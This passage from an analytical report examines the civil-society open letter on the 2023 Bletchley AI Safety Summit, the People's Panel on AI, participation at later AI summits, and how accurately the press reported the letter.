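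They were much more specific than the letter. They wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, then require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use. They also called for a route to redress for people harmed by AI, legal liability for companies, and new powers for regulators to impose penalties. The signatories rejected voluntary measures as a substitute. They wanted researchers at the new safety institutes to be independent of industry and to study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories. Governments, they said, should not wait for more research before making transparency and testing compulsory.

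The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for the diverse communities that AI affects. Because they had been given seats, their admission is stronger evidence for the letter's complaint than objections from the excluded groups.

It also shows how little attending could achieve. The government recorded in its summary of the summit that participants wanted current harms treated as no less urgent than the dangers of frontier AI, and that several wanted voluntary commitments eventually put into law. But the companies' promise to allow testing remained voluntary and covered only extreme risks.

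### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, one of the letter's coordinators, ran a small trial of what it was asking for. HVM, the company that ran the discussions, wrote in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) that the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, would select 12 members of the public. Eleven took part, including retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. Over four days they questioned experts, tried AI tools, went to fringe events and watched the summit's livestream.

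They made seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens as well as experts and governments.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities.
4. Training for people whose work will change, perhaps with a fund that employers pay into.
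5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong.

Most of these are about who should decide, which is unsurprising because a campaign for public participation organised the panel. The employers' fund and the flight recorder are more concrete. The recorder is a sensible idea and would suit frontier models as well as the software that dismissed the Uber drivers.

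The panel's verdict on the week is more revealing because it differed from the coordinators' position. Members wanted to hear more about current harms, especially through social media, the power of technologists, and "practical safety systems" for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They were also glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of safety. Eleven people cannot represent a country, but the members of this panel saw no need to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks.

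The panel also showed that members of the public can come to understand the subject quickly. Tennison and Davies report that the members were fearful at first and became more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do. Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive of techUK, came to hear the recommendations and said that "we haven't heard enough from the people". But the panel met alongside the summit, not in it, so its work doesn't show whether ministers would have acted on what its members said.

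### From Seoul to Geneva

Later summits had broader participation. At Seoul in May 2024, civil-society groups were still asking for workers and the public to be included, and for compulsory safety commitments from companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The French organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 partly met these demands by making the future of work one of five themes and setting up a steering committee and working groups that included civil society. More than 1,000 people took part. Linda Griffin of Mozilla praised the French for "broadening the tent", and Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped it would prove "the floor and not the ceiling" for participation.

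The Paris summit was far more open than Bletchley, but its results did not reflect the wider attendance. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Soon afterwards, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit, even though bias had been included at Bletchley and Sunak had promised that the institute would examine it.

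The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first of the AI summits open to the general public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the Indian organisers recorded 600,000 participants. The organisers put civil-society sessions on the official programme, but did not admit civil society on the day Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and technology executives. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, whose commitments were again voluntary. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "participation paradox" that hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. Chinasa Okolo and Alondra Nelson, two of the 12 who signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley,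 had much the same complaint about New Delhi, although Bletchley had only 150 participants.

The most exclusive summit did not clearly produce the firmest commitments. Bletchley secured a testing agreement with leading developers and a declaration that both the United States and China signed. But Seoul was arguably firmer on company conduct, since 16 companies promised there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Paris took place in the first weeks of a new American administration hostile to regulation, and a shorter guest list would probably not have persuaded it to sign. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, comes close to crediting exclusivity when it argues that Paris exposed "deep fractures" and that a narrower approach focused on security risks may be more practical. But its argument is for a narrow subject, which does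 not require keeping unions out.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to involve civil society in designing the agenda and to help people with visas and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities. Hickok and colleagues see a deeper problem in how the summits work, with no permanent secretariat, no standard way for outside groups to submit proposals and no body that checks whether governments and companies kept their promises from the previous summit. Each host starts afresh, so campaigners often learn how to take part too late to influence the text.

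## How the press reported the letter

The Financial Times had the story as an exclusive, according to the coordinators' record of the coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances*. The record covers 30 October to 6 November 2023 and has 49 numbered entries: 39 online items, two news agencies (AFP and AP) and eight broadcasts. They range from the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news to the trade magazine Industrial Equipment News.

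### What the media log can show

The log is the fullest record of the coverage, but campaigners compiled it, presumably to show how widely their message had spread. Its figure of 49 may overstate the number of news stories about the letter. The coordinators described the online items as "mostly" about the letter and its press release. One of them, Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, covers the attendees' statement and a separate letter in which the Mozilla Foundation argued for openness in AI, but does not mention the letter to Sunak.

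The coordinators also counted some stories more than once. ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and Industrial Equipment News all ran the same AP article, and AP also has its own entry. CNBC's guide to who was going to the summit appears again under NBC. Economic Times, Africanews and TRT World share a headline about the UK kicking off the first AI safety summit. Merging these repeats leaves 43 entries, and the AFP entry is probably another repeat.

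In other places the log undercounts the coverage. One entry stands for eight regional BBC radio stations and another for three appearances on LBC News. The log also omits the local news site About Manchester and the religion and politics site Ekklesia, which both ran the opening of the press release nearly word for word.

The list mixes news and opinion. All three Guardian links lead to the paper's opinion section, so they do not show that its reporters covered the letter. The third, *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, is dated 16 November, ten days after the log's period ends. In it, von Thun and a co-author agreed with critics that the summit had put large technology companies ahead of civil society and far-fetched dangers ahead of everyday ones. The Financial Times appears twice, once for its exclusive and once for a reader's letter that mentioned the open letter.

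The broadcasts probably reached the most people. Spokespeople for Connected by Data appeared on all eight, including ABC in Australia, Sky News Arabia and BBC Three Counties Radio, the local station for Bletchley. The coordinators recorded no running times or quotations, so their log doesn't show how much of their case viewers and listeners heard.

The letter's website had 4,600 unique visitors "as at 6 November 2024". The year is probably a typo for 2023, since the rest of the log ends on 6 November 2023. Either way, far more people must have heard about the letter from journalists than read it on the site.

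### Six reports compared

Computer Weekly, the left-wing daily Morning Star and the business technology site Verdict each published an article about the letter. Three other reports, all previews of the summit, mentioned it in passing: PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Chan's AP story *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity*, and an AFP story that Malay Mail ran on 31 October.

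| Report | What it led with | Where the letter appeared | The government's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | Big Tech's dominance and the exclusion of workers | Throughout | Sunak's speech of 26 October |
| Morning Star | The exclusion of unions and rights groups | Throughout | None |
| Verdict | Workers at risk of being marginalised | Throughout | Matt Clifford's reason for inviting only 100 people |
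| PoliticsHome | Doubts about the summit's focus | Midway, under "Limited voices at the table" | No answer to the letter |
| AP (Chan) | Fears about frontier AI | In the 21st of 29 paragraphs | One sentence saying the mix of guests would be right |
| AFP (Malay Mail) | The leaders and executives due to attend | In the last two paragraphs | A spokesman on attendance, much earlier in the story |

The letter got the most space in publications with specialist or sympathetic readers. Newspapers and websites around the world reprinted the two agencies' stories, but one agency gave the letter a single sentence and the other gave it two short paragraphs. None of the six reports includes a government response to the letter itself. Computer Weekly used Sunak's earlier speech, which explained the focus on extreme risks but could not address the complaint about unions. AFP quoted Sunak's spokesman calling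 it an "enormous achievement" to get the right people around the table, but the quotation follows a sentence about which world leaders were coming.

Chan gave more space to other critics than to the letter, and they arguably made its case better. Deb Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP about British police facial recognition that wrongly flagged Black people much more often, and about an algorithm that had botched school exam results. The letter has no examples as specific as these. Chan ended with two paragraphs from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank that had just published a report with its own proposals.

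A week before the letter, Byline Times had asked in *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) why the government would not tell the public who was attending. Once the summit began, many editors were more interested in one guest, Elon Musk. His name appears in six of the web addresses in the media log, while workers or unions appear in five. Those five are from Verdict, two employment trade publications, a left-wing news site and Business Insider, whose address also includes Musk's name. Sky News began its headline with Musk and the head of OpenAI and ended it with the letter's phrase "here and now".

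Trade reporters, by contrast, emphasised the parts of the letter relevant to their readers. *Unions criticise Government for leaving workers out of AI summit* (2023), an HR Grapevine article for personnel managers, opened with the charge that ministers had put "big tech" before workers. International Employment Lawyer opened similarly. Neither began with existential risk, although the letter's complaint about the agenda is at least as prominent as its complaint about companies.

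### Errors and borrowed phrases

Verdict made the worst mistake by attributing the letter to "over 100 union groups and officials". This description leaves out Amnesty International, Mozilla and the academics, and makes a broad coalition look like a group of unions defending their members. Verdict also described the excluded workers as those most at risk of being "displaced by AI", a harm the letter does not mention. It filled out the story with a software executive's thoughts on human creativity and a forecast that the AI market would be worth over $900 billion by 2030.

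Computer Weekly's article is the most thorough of the six, but it calls Kate Bell "Katy" and the National Education Union the "National Union of Education". More seriously, it reports the letter as saying that affected workers and communities had "no representation" at the summit. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised those groups, which is a weaker claim.

Several reporters also attributed quotations from the press release to the letter itself. Computer Weekly did this with Abby Burke's "future, apocalyptic risks", and PoliticsHome with Adam Cantwell-Corn's "narrow interests". The release mixes extracts from the letter with quotations from the coordinators, so a reporter in a hurry could easily confuse the two. FE News, an education site, avoided the problem by printing the release almost unchanged. EM360Tech's *Why the UK's AI Safety Summit Failed Before it Started* also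 reused Burke's words.

As a result, many readers saw a harsher version of the letter than the one people had signed. This brought the campaign publicity but also made it easier to dismiss. Emran Mian's complaint to MPs about overdone reporting was more justified as a criticism of the coverage than of the letter.

The Morning Star quoted the letter at length but left out the sentence about existential risk, joining the passages on either side of it. Its readers learned that unions felt excluded and that people were being sacked by algorithm, but not what the signatories thought the summit was discussing instead.

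Davenport's article for the campaigning site Left Foot Forward, *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government’s ‘narrow and restricted’ AI*, is one of the most partisan items in the log. Davenport interviewed Pakes, the deputy general secretary of Prospect, which had signed the letter. The letter lists the summit's agenda and guest list as separate complaints, but Pakes thought the agenda led to the guest list. He argued that if ministers talk about AI as though it were the film *Terminator*, it becomes something "which only clever people can understand" and everyone else loses their say. This is a plausible account of how a subject can narrow an invitation list. Pakes also called the focus on catastrophe "a deliberate strategy" to overlook work, but gave no evidence for this. The article includes no response from the government.

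### Where "missed opportunity" came from

The think tank IPPR had used the phrase "missed opportunity" five days before the letter, in a press release of 25 October headlined *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023). IPPR meant something different by it. Its researchers feared that relying on voluntary commitments would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They wanted a national monitoring body with statutory powers and an industrial strategy to direct AI towards public goods such as better health. They did not complain in the release about the guest list or the absence of unions.

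The letter probably applied the phrase "missed opportunity" to the exclusion of workers. AP and AFP both quoted the phrase from the letter. AFP also used it as a subheading, though the section under it opens with the absence of G7 leaders. After the summit's first day, Computer Weekly wrote that unions and civil society had "widely panned" the event as a missed opportunity, and gave the letter's reasons. Progressive Britain's *Missed opportunity in AI Summit*, an opinion piece from the same week, regretted that jobs were "off the menu".

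The phrase "missed opportunity" is so common that it is hard to trace to one source. Not every critic was thinking of workers. The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), for example, noted the shortage of start-ups. The criticism also never became the general verdict on the summit. Computer Weekly's review said others regarded the event as a historic milestone.

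### What the coverage achieved

Connected by Data claimed in its annual report that its campaigning around the summit got "over 50 media hits within a week". The log has 49 entries, or 58 if each regional BBC station and each LBC appearance is counted separately. The claim is therefore fair as a count of appearances, but it would be much too high as a count of separate news stories about the letter.

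The organisation's larger claims are harder to support. It wrote that the letter lent weight to the civil-society groups inside the summit. Some of those groups issued a similar statement, but that does not show that the letter helped them. Scientific American reported their statement at length without mentioning the letter.

Connected by Data also credited the letter with "forcing politicians to address the role of workers and civil society". The best evidence for this is in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), a blog post by the Institute for the Future of Work, which noted that work was not on the summit's formal agenda but Sunak talked about it in his closing speech. Civil society may have prompted him, but the Americans may have too. Joe Biden's executive order that week and a speech that Kamala Harris left Bletchley to give both had a good deal about work in them. Sunak also dismissed calls for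 swift regulation in his closing speech. "Forcing" is therefore too strong a word for the few remarks the politicians made.

Three months later, policy showed no sign of change. In the TUC's *Government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work* (2024), its general secretary, Paul Nowak, complained that unions "have been marginalised along with broader civil society", almost the same words as the letter had used. The TUC had begun its main attempt to change the law before the letter, in September 2023, when it set up the taskforce that would draft its AI bill.

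Connected by Data's annual report describes two other campaigns with a clearer route to policy. The organisation gave evidence to MPs on the government's data protection bill and drafted amendments to it. The bill fell before the 2024 election, largely because of the election's timing. The organisation also wrote a report with the Wales TUC on how workers understood AI. Ceri Williams of the Wales TUC said this led to a government committee that would introduce guidance on AI for key public-sector workers. In both cases the campaigners took a specific issue to people who could act on it, whereas the letter called for a "powerful say" without specifying the details.

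The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* later named unions as partners in an AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. According to the Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*, the general secretary of Prospect, one of the letter's signatories, was to co-chair a new alliance on entry-level jobs. The TUC called the announcements "tentative first steps". Labour was in power by then, which is a more likely reason for the change than the letter. In 2023, Usdaw's general secretary had blamed the unions' exclusion on thirteen years of Conservative prime ministers.
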